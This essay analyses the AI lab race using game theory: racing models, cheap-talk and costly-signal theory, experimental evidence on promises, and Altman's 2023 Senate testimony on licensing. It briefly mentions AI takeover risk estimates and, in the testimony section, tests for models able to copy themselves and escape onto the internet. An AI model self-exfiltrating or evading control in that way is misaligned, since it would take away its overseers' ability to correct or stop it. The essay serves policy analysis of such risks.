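Askell and her colleagues did not think a race to the bottom was inevitable. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but noted that latecomers do better in many markets because they can learn from the pioneer. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they found this implausible and warned that treating companies this way can make them behave this way. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they have mostly avoided a race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her colleagues thought the most likely reason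 was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for unsafe products.

### A race in which the careful team loses

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety a team can maintain while competing with others to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

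Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leading team is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5,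 the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

Every team in this example considers a disaster the worst possible result. The most capable team still accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because any more caution would let a less careful rival win.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when the largest possible gap in capability matters as much as dropping all precautions:

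| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, teams know nobody's capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, teams know everybody's capabilities | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, teams know nobody's capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, teams know everybody's capabilities | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of rivals' progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. Frontier labs are nearer to this informed case, since they publish benchmark scores and watch each other's releases, though they keep their newest models secret. A pacing scheme would therefore do better to show rivals that a lab is keeping its safety promises than to reveal its exact progress.

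In this simplified model, the race happens once, all the teams are equally hostile, and they cannot sign agreements or inspect each other, although Armstrong and colleagues thought friendlier teams might agree to take fewer risks. The model supports the idea that competition can push well-meaning people into recklessness, but not the idea that no lab has any choice, because the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. Once the lead is as large as the enmity between teams, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

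### The leaders helped to make the race

Most of the people who now describe this competition as a trap chose to join it by founding a lab. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he, Altman and several others founded at the end of 2015. Amodei led research there before he and a group of colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, about two weeks before the release of the pause letter, which he signed.

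Altman reasoned that AI was coming anyway, so better people should build it. Amodei still reasons in a similar way, and wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But each founder who acted on the belief that AI was coming anyway made it more likely to come whatever the others did. In the model with public information and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

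The teams in the model are all alike, but Amodei answers that a careful newcomer might make the others more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that staying in front to influence the others also speeds up the whole field. It is hard to say which effect has been larger, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic.

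His answer is also in tension with the structural argument. If responsible practices attract the best researchers and customers, then caution brings a lab commercial benefits as well as disadvantages. Some kinds of caution may help a lab compete while others set it back. Publishing a risk report probably costs a company much less than delaying the training of its newest model for six months.

Competition could still bind these companies today, even though they helped to create it. But each founder had the option of not competing and decided that it mattered to be among the people building AI. This makes it somewhat more likely that they would enjoy overtaking a rival who slowed down. Musk's case looks worst, because he already had a new lab that could have caught up during the pause he was asking for.

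### How much a slower lab would lose

Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A lab that stopped for half a year would therefore probably fall behind its rivals.

A lab that slowed down alone might lose customers only temporarily. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month, and no lab stayed on top for long, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Customers who switch so readily would soon leave a lab that fell behind, but would come back once it had a better model, so the lab would lose some months of revenue. It would lose much more if AI systems were speeding up their own development, because a rival's small lead could grow before the slower lab recovered.

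A lab that is ahead has the most room to slow down. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. It was beating OpenAI and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If so, a lab can lose part of its lead several times and still end up in front.

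Some slowdowns affect every lab, so none loses its position. In January Hassabis said that shortages of memory chips and other components were holding the industry back, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", according to Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Someone who preferred a shared slowdown to a race would welcome such a shortage. But Hassabis could not have ended it, so he gave up nothing by accepting it.

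### Whether rivals would follow

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. Six days later, the leaders of the four labs endorsed a slower pace. Berkowitz described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost.

Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, but the week's events gave anyone who expected rival leaders to reject the whole idea reason to reconsider. Suppose each lab had put the chance that the others would slow down at 40%, and those events raised its estimate to 60%. That would be enough for the lab to switch from racing to slowing down in the version of the assurance game with a 50% threshold, but not in the version where slowing alone has a payoff of −3. Reducing the harm to a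 lab that slows down first can therefore matter as much as increasing trust.

An explicit agreement would be the simplest way to increase trust, but antitrust law might prevent one, as Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Two labs that trusted each other would also have to consider the other labs, and Zuckerberg's refusal in July to support pacing gave them a reason to doubt that everyone near the frontier would join.

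### Whether the danger would remain

Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab was ahead. This is right if the danger comes only from the first system to pass some threshold. But every lab that runs powerful AI agents can have an accident of its own, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. If three labs each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 27%. If one lab stopped, that would fall to 19%.

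Dropping out can also reduce the pressure on the labs that remain. If three teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader must limit its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, which puts the risk of disaster at 90%. If the second team withdraws, the lead and the safety level both rise to 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. If the leader withdraws instead, the second team wins with a lead of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

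The result changes if the third team has a capability of 0.85. The leader's withdrawal would then leave two teams only 0.05 apart and raise the risk to 95%. A leader who says that stopping would do no good, or would make things worse, is making a claim about how close the labs behind him are to one another.

### The argument from China

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters." Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI, though it thinks they already have a substantial advantage in computing power.

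One reply is that if American labs slowed down, the Chinese labs that copy them would slow down too. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. They also use methods that American researchers discovered, and they could steal models outright. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published about a week after the employees' statement, puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If the lead is six months, that means Chinese labs would move at half speed without an American frontier to copy.

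The AI Futures Project also pointed out that American labs cannot yet stop foreign governments from stealing their models. China might therefore get superhuman AI soon after the United States did, no matter how fast the labs moved. If the labs used a slowdown to improve their security, they could even have a longer lead when it mattered most.

These are rough estimates. *America First*, an essay that makes a similar argument about open models, describes its reasoning as speculative. It also suggests that American labs could delay public releases without slowing their internal work nearly as much. Such a delay would preserve the American lead and deprive foreign labs of models to copy, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the labs.

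The reply works against Bessent's claim only for a limited time, because a one-year pause might be feasible but the many years that Lifland wants would not be. The AI Futures Project illustrated the benefit of acting alone with an example in which careful American regulation, without China's participation, cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The remaining risk would be enormous, but the reduction would still be valuable.

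The argument from competition with China is weakest against safety measures that barely slow development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. Yet politicians and lobbyists have used China to argue against regulation in general. A tech lobbyist quoted by Lawfare said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Technology executives helped spread this view. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War".

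No one has really tested whether China would refuse to pause. Amodei's September plan asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing responded with hostility. But the plan combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, and Beijing might still accept a slowdown on equal terms.

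By November, Bessent said that the two countries would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce the risks. They planned a dialogue on superintelligence in Shenzhen, where they would share testing methods and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure slows anyone down, but governments that test models in similar ways and report incidents to each other would find it easier to check compliance with a later agreement.

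### Going first

Even if all three premises are roughly true, a leader can do more than make a conditional offer. In the assurance game, if one lab visibly slows down, its rival gets 3 for slowing and 2 for racing, so the rival does best to slow down too. A leader who believes that his rivals share his preferences and can verify his slowdown should therefore go first. If he refuses, he must either doubt one of those things or not have the preferences he claims.

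Lifland recommends that the United States pause immediately, which would be a version of this because it would show China that America was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

A lab could try the same thing for a month, slowing down while its rival races and going back to racing if the rival doesn't join it. With the payoffs of the ordinary assurance game, the lab loses one point in the first month, and each month of slowing together brings two points more than racing. If the rival joined for the next eleven months, the lab would gain 22 points, so the trial makes sense if the rival has more than about a 5% chance of following. If slowing alone scores −3, the lab loses four points in the first month and the required chance is about 18%.

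This assumes that the lab can make up the lost month later. If the lost month did ten points of lasting damage, the trial in the ordinary game would lose the lab 11 points and would need a 50% chance of success to be worthwhile.

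## When a promise tells its hearers anything

A lab that will not slow down first can still say that it is willing to. That statement alone can change the race if it makes rivals trust the lab enough that slowing down becomes their best choice too. Whether rivals should believe it depends mostly on what the lab would gain by deceiving them.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice to send, do not bind the sender and that the listener cannot check. Farrell and Rabin argued in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such messages often carry information, because listeners act on what they hear and their actions may harm a speaker who misleads them.

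Their first example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, which the employer does not. One job is demanding and suits able people, the other suits less able people, and Sally would be happier in the one that matches her ability. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can just ask her. In the second example, the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work. Sally now wants that job whatever her ability, so she would claim high ability regardless and the employer would learn nothing from her answer.

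An AI company's chief executive can be in both positions at once, because he has several audiences. He would like regulators and job candidates to think he is careful whether or not he is, so they learn little when he says he is. A request that governments build tools for inspecting labs is more informative, because a leader who meant to keep racing would have less reason to want them. The tools would take away his best excuse for racing and could be used to catch him. The request is still not conclusive, because he might expect the government to do nothing.

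Many real cases lie between Sally's two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows some quantity and may want the listener to overestimate it a little. Suppose a company's caution lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants to trust the company exactly as much as it deserves, and the company wants 0.1 more. If the company could name an exact figure, it would add 0.1, the public would subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and soon the public could learn nothing from the figures.

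The public can still learn something from two rough messages. It takes "we have a long way to go" to mean a caution between 0 and 0.3, and gives the company a trust of 0.15, the average. It takes "we are careful" to mean a caution between 0.3 and 1, and gives a trust of 0.65. A company with a caution of 0.2 would like a trust of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says it has a long way to go. But if companies wanted 0.25 more trust than they deserved, all of them would call themselves careful, and the public would learn nothing even from these two messages.

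When a speaker's interests partly conflict with his listeners', a rough statement may be the most they can believe, so a vague speaker isn't always evading the question. This is a fair defense of a leader who is vague about how worried he is. But it doesn't excuse vague terms in an offer to slow down, because rivals who want to accept need to know what to do.

### Aumann's argument

Promises differ from statements about ability or caution because the speaker can still decide whether to make them true. Farrell and Rabin gave two tests. A promise is self-committing if keeping it is the speaker's best choice once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is driving to, her message passes both tests, so her friend can safely go there too.

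In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will slow down" fails both, because a lab there wants its rival to slow but would rather race itself.

In the assurance game, the promise is self-committing, because a lab whose rival slows gets 3 for slowing and 2 for racing. But it is not self-signalling, because a lab would make it whatever it intended to do. If its rival slows, a lab that means to race gets 2 instead of 1, and a lab that means to slow gets 3 instead of 0, so both would promise to slow. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and concluded that an agreement to cooperate in such a game gives no information about what the players will do.

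Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would still help. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of events matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if a lab decides to race and then chooses its words. But a lab that speaks before deciding will consider what its rival is now likely to do. If the promise has made the rival more than 50% likely to slow down, slowing down becomes the speaker's best choice too.

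On this view, a promise can remove the distrust that keeps labs racing in the assurance game. But rivals cannot see which game the speaker is playing. When Altman or Amodei talks about slowing down, his competitors have to judge both whether he trusts them and whether he would like to overtake them.

A large enough penalty for breaking promises would deter false ones. In the assurance game, a lab that means to race gains one point if its rival believes its promise to slow down, so a penalty of more than one point would leave it no reason to make that promise. In the prisoner's dilemma the gain is three points (4 rather than 1), so the penalty would have to be more than three points.

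### Offers with a condition attached

If a lab promises unconditionally to slow down in January, people can check then whether it did. An offer to slow down if rivals do commits the lab to nothing unless they slow down, so a leader who thinks they won't can make the offer with little risk of having to act on it.

A leader with no wish to slow down can still profit from offering to. If slowing down would cost his company $10 billion and he sees a 1% chance of having to honor the offer, its expected cost is $100 million. If he also thinks he could back out seven times in ten, perhaps by disputing whether his rivals had really slowed, the expected cost falls to $30 million. The offer is then profitable if it earns goodwill worth more than that.

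A leader's expectations when he makes a promise therefore matter as much as his words. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, points out that Amodei has called the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. By his own estimate, then, Anthropic would probably not have to act on an offer that depended on such an agreement. Because he has said this openly, listeners can rightly give such an offer less weight.

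Since an honest leader also has good reason to attach a condition, the condition doesn't show which kind of leader is speaking.

Farrell and Rabin analyzed an offer of the same form, in which one of two firms sharing a market tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They took this to mean that each firm will hold back until one of them cheats, after which both return to full production. The offer is self-committing if the firms care enough about the future, but it isn't self-signalling, because a firm that planned to cheat would still want its rival to hold back for one period. Yet Farrell and Rabin noted that antitrust law discourages such talk between competitors on the suspicion that it works, and that experiments generally support this suspicion.

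The lab that cheats in that example gains from the time before its rival finds out. If two labs slow at the same moment, and each can see at once whether the other has done so, neither can race ahead while the other holds back. The only remaining outcomes are that both slow, which is worth 3 to each, or both race, which is worth 1 to each. Even a lab in the prisoner's dilemma prefers 3. The offer then works like a contract, and the labs can rely on it without knowing whether the person who made it was sincere.

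Inspection can deter cheating without catching it immediately. Suppose that two labs in the prisoner's dilemma agree to slow down for a year, and that the agreement ends as soon as inspectors catch a cheat. A lab that cheats from the start gets 4 points for each hidden month and 1 for each month afterwards, while an honest lab gets 3 every month. A lab gains by cheating only if it goes undetected for more than eight months. If each hidden month also brought three points of lasting advantage, because AI was speeding up its own development, the threshold would fall to four months.

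*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about countries. Limits on the size of training runs could give both sides time for safety work, but each side would need a way to verify that the other was complying. If an agreement is meant to slow the race, inspectors must also check the pace of development. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an agreement with audits but no limit on pace can reduce risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up.

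Sincere labs may also fail to agree on terms. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, though one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a favorite, they still haven't agreed where to go. By July 2026 Anthropic had described a verified pause among leading labs, Altman and Pachocki an international organization, and Hassabis an American standards body. Even if all of them were sincere, they may have given their rivals nothing definite to join.

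### Promises in the laboratory

Aumann's argument implies that if a promise gives no information about what a player will do, it should not change how people play. Charness (2000) tested this prediction in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* with 252 people, nearly all students, at a university in Barcelona. They played in pairs for ten rounds, with a new random partner each round, and earned about $10 on average.

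Each player could cooperate or play safe. If both cooperated, each got 90 points, and if both played safe, each got 70. If only one cooperated, the safe player got 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. A player who meant to play safe therefore still wanted the partner to cooperate, as Aumann's argument requires. Before each round, one of the two players marked their intended choice on a slip of paper.

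When players sent the slip first and chose afterwards, 95% of them promised to cooperate, and both partners did so in 86% of games, compared with 16% without slips. The slips worked about equally well in all three versions, although a player had to be 67% sure of the partner's cooperation for cooperating to be worthwhile in the mildest version and 88% sure in the harshest. When the sender had to choose before writing the slip, both partners cooperated in only 38% of games, which seems to support Farrell's point about the order of events. The groups varied widely in this case, with some cooperating almost always and others almost never.

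Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma. Players promised to cooperate 71 times but kept the promise 7 times. Both partners cooperated in 2% of games.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, got a much less encouraging result. Their main experiment had 160 participants in Manchester, who met a different opponent in each of ten rounds. In the games with talk, both players announced their intentions by computer at the same time. In one game, a safe player got 700 if the opponent also played safe and 900 if the opponent cooperated, so Aumann's argument applied. Both players promised to cooperate 130 times, but both kept the promise only 32 times, or 25%. In another game, a safe player got 800 either way, so had no reason to deceive the opponent. Both players cooperated after 137 of 148 mutual promises in that game, or 93%.

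| Experiment | Who made promises | Both cooperated, without promises | Both cooperated, with promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, promise before choice | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, choice before promise | One player | 16% | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One player | No comparison | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe player gains from deceit | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe player gains nothing from deceit | Both players | 2% | 70% |

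Charness repeated the first of these Manchester games in Barcelona with a promise from only one player, and both players cooperated 84% of the time. He suggested that promises from both sides at once may be harder to interpret, or that people trust a written slip more than a message on a screen, but he could not confirm either explanation.

In a third game, Clark and colleagues gave players who chose the safe option a reason to want their opponents to choose it too, which made promises to cooperate credible. Players honored 18 of 25 mutual promises. But about half of all announcements were now for the safe option, and most pairs ended up choosing it, so people who can make a believable promise to cooperate do not always want to.

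Another kind of experiment measures how many people would act on "I will if you will." Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it returned 1.6 to the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. A random draw then chose one member of each group whose table counted for real money.

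Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did, and 14% matched the others up to about half the tokens and then gave less. Only 4 of the 44 matched the others exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than their partners, and Fischbacher and colleagues expected this to make contributions spiral downwards if the game went on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a similar result for labs in a model without any such human bias. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way.

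*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that conditional cooperation was still the most common behavior, though free riding was frequent. But when players in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022) chose how to respond in eight versions of the prisoner's dilemma, few returned cooperation in all eight. Players returned cooperation more often when they had less to gain by cheating and when cheating would hurt their partner more. Both the gain and the harm may be very large for a frontier lab, so the first would make it less likely to return cooperation and the second more likely.

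There is little reason to think lab leaders resemble the Zurich students. If they did, there would be about a 75% chance that any four of them included at least one who would never slow down. The students risked a few dollars, decided for themselves and stayed anonymous, whereas a chief executive risks billions, answers to a board and investors, and will meet the same rivals again. The students' tables were also binding, but no random draw will force a lab to carry out its offer.

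The players in Barcelona and Manchester also knew each other's payoffs, which the labs do not. If a rival thought Altman was equally likely to be in Charness's cooperation game or prisoner's dilemma, and expected him to behave as the students did, it would give his promise to slow down about a 52% chance of being true. That is barely enough to make slowing worthwhile in the ordinary assurance game, and far too little when slowing alone does serious harm.

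The order of events may also count against the labs. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. Amodei published his call for a slower pace in September. The contracts make his situation look more like the Barcelona games in which the sender chose first and promised afterwards. They do not prove that he had already decided to race, because computing power can serve customers and safety research as well as larger training runs.

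The experiments do refute the strongest form of the cheap-talk reading, which holds that listeners can never learn anything from a promise that serves the speaker. Sometimes they can, but small changes in what people stand to gain can turn a promise they should believe into one they should ignore.

### Signals that cost something

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can convey information that words can't. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but able people need less effort to get a degree. If the better job it leads to is worth the effort for able people but not for less able people, only able people will get the degree. Employers can then treat it as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

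The same logic applies to a lab. Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth $2 billion, and that delaying a new model costs $3 billion in revenue. A leader who cares about safety values the delay itself at $1.5 billion, so his net cost is $1.5 billion and he delays. A leader who doesn't care faces the full $3 billion and goes ahead. If the delay cost $1 billion, both would delay, and if it cost $4 billion, neither would. In either case, outsiders would learn nothing about which leader cares. A delay is informative only if it costs more than an insincere leader would accept but less than a sincere one would, so even a large sacrifice may not show that a leader is sincere.

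*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a country's leader can send a costly signal. He can sink costs by paying now, whatever he does later, as when he mobilizes troops. Or he can tie his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, as when he makes a public commitment that voters will punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

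A lab sinks a cost when it pays for the equipment to verify a pause, and ties its hands when it publishes a date, a measurable limit on training and a penalty for exceeding it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI and counts public commitments to test models as tying hands. How much such a commitment constrains a lab depends on its wording. According to the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Aumann shared with Thomas Schelling, public promises can work because breaking them is embarrassing, but commitments achieve little if they are easy to reverse.

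Both kinds of signal weaken as the gains from breaking a promise grow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They concluded that sunk costs would do little to reassure those countries. An aggressive government has more to gain from lulling its adversaries than a peaceful one does, so it would accept the same losses, wait until it had the decisive system and then attack. Tying hands would work only if the penalty exceeded everything the government could gain by breaking its word.

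Patell and Guest were writing about governments, but the same reasoning would apply to a lab that expected to gain an overwhelming lead through recursive self-improvement. Such a lab might accept a damaging delay this year to gain its rivals' trust. The more a leader believes AI executives' claims about how powerful coming systems will be, the less others can infer about his intentions from a sacrifice of ordinary size.

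They also warned that intentions change, because new people take over and power can change those who hold it. For example, Hassabis's sincerity when he ran Google DeepMind is weak evidence of what Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would do now.

One of the more promising devices in *Demonstrating Restraint* is a deposit that the party making a commitment gets back by honoring it. A lab could place $1 billion with a third party and lose it if inspectors found that the lab had broken a pacing agreement. With a 50% chance of detection, this would deter cheating worth up to $500 million. The deposit would work regardless of how anyone felt about broken promises, but it would have to be enormous to deter a lab that thought it was about to win the AI race.

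### Repeated dealings and reputation

Critics of the cheap-talk reading can reply that a chief executive's public promises usually have consequences, because labs deal with the same rivals, officials and customers year after year. In his Nobel Prize lecture, Aumann said that trust, loyalty and revenge can arise in repeated games from players who do what is best for themselves. Farrell and Rabin noted that an offer to hold back would become self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheat much worse off than if the two sides had never begun to cooperate.

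People may also dislike lying for its own sake. Farrell and Rabin observed that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models such cases, which fall between cheap talk and statements the listener can verify. If lying is at all unpleasant or risky, speakers have a small reason to be truthful even in ordinary speech, and that reason will be stronger for a leader who repeats the same promise in public for years.

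Employees are probably the audience best able to punish a broken promise. Frontier labs depend on a limited number of researchers, who can see much of what their company does and could leave for a rival. Coxon's resignation shows that some will give up a job over safety. If enough of them joined Anthropic because of its promises, breaking those promises would drive away people the company can't easily replace. But many employees own shares and would lose money if the company kept a promise to slow down, so some may prefer that it have a good excuse not to.

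Voters are less certain to punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment which concluded that fear of public disapproval can make a country's assurances credible, but they doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. This evidence concerns governments. Voters cannot remove the head of a company, although they can elect people who will regulate it.

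Any of these audiences must notice a broken promise before it can punish one. If breaking its word would cost a lab $5 billion in lost trust, but outsiders have only a 20% chance of establishing the breach, the expected penalty is $1 billion. Vague conditions lower that chance, and so does leaving open who will judge whether they have been met, as Anthropic did in June. Some promises also lapse without a clear breach. OpenAI left its Charter's pledge to stop competing out of its newer principles but kept the Charter on its website, so anyone who wanted to hold the company to the pledge had no obvious time to complain.

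## Requests for binding rules, from Altman's 2023 testimony to 2026

Altman asked the US Senate for binding rules on AI companies in May 2023, and Amodei did the same two months later. In 2026 Amodei and Hassabis published much more detailed proposals. Some of the rules they wanted would have changed how their own companies worked, while others mostly required what those companies were already doing.

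### Altman before the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He appeared with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who often criticizes AI companies, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman said in his opening remarks that government regulation would be "critical". He suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold.

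Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make. He wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capability and to take the license away from companies that broke safety standards. He wanted models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape onto the internet. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that revoking a license could put a company out of business, Altman said the agency clearly should have that power.

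Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should lie. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train a model, and that the limit could change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, though he thought this would be harder. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to influence people's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

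Altman wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He worried about rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not, so he wanted lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use and modify. He did not want to exempt them completely, because a smaller model could still do great harm. He also warned that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead.

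Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was milder. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" and incentives to comply, and did not mention a new agency. Registration is much weaker than licensing, which lets a government refuse permission. A government that only registers models may learn about a dangerous one without being able to stop it. Congress could have given Altman what he asked for in writing without creating the agency he described to Kennedy.

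Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman about the pause letter that Musk and Marcus had signed in March. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. A six-month pause would therefore have had little effect on OpenAI, but he declined to support one. He preferred standards that a model must meet before training, and asked whether a first pause would simply lead to another. His refusal is some evidence that he wanted more than to look responsible, though he may only have feared the precedent.

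### How the senators and the other witnesses responded

Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Senators Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch both wanted a regulatory agency. Welch had already sponsored a bill to create one and thought Congress could never keep up with technology by itself.

Other senators doubted that an agency would work. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow, since they can take a decade or more. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies would "run circles around" any new agency that didn't have enough money and scientific expertise.

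Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, because existing regulators could act. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine needing a specialized agency, she said "absolutely".

Montgomery's first answer shows that a large technology company could appear at the same hearing without asking for licenses, so Altman's request was more than a courtesy that any executive would have offered. But IBM was not among the leaders in building the most capable models, so a license for such models would have mattered much less to it.

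Marcus supported an agency, preferably at cabinet level, but wanted companies to carry more of the burden of proof. Before releasing a product to something like 100 million people, a company would have to persuade outside scientists that its benefits outweighed its harms, as drug makers must persuade the Food and Drug Administration. The agency could also recall products already on the market. Marcus's review would depend on how many people would use a product, rather than on how capable the model was, as in Altman's proposal. Altman described ChatGPT as already a household name, so Marcus's review would probably have applied to OpenAI sooner.

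Marcus, who had told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us", said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him. A critic's favorable impression deserves some weight, but it concerned Altman's fears, not his willingness to obey a regulator. Blumenthal also thought the witnesses were genuinely willing to take part, though he had seen many industries support rules in general and then oppose every actual rule.

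At first, licenses would have required little new work from OpenAI. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted them as models approached AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, after more than six months of evaluation. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously, much as Altman's proposed standards would require.

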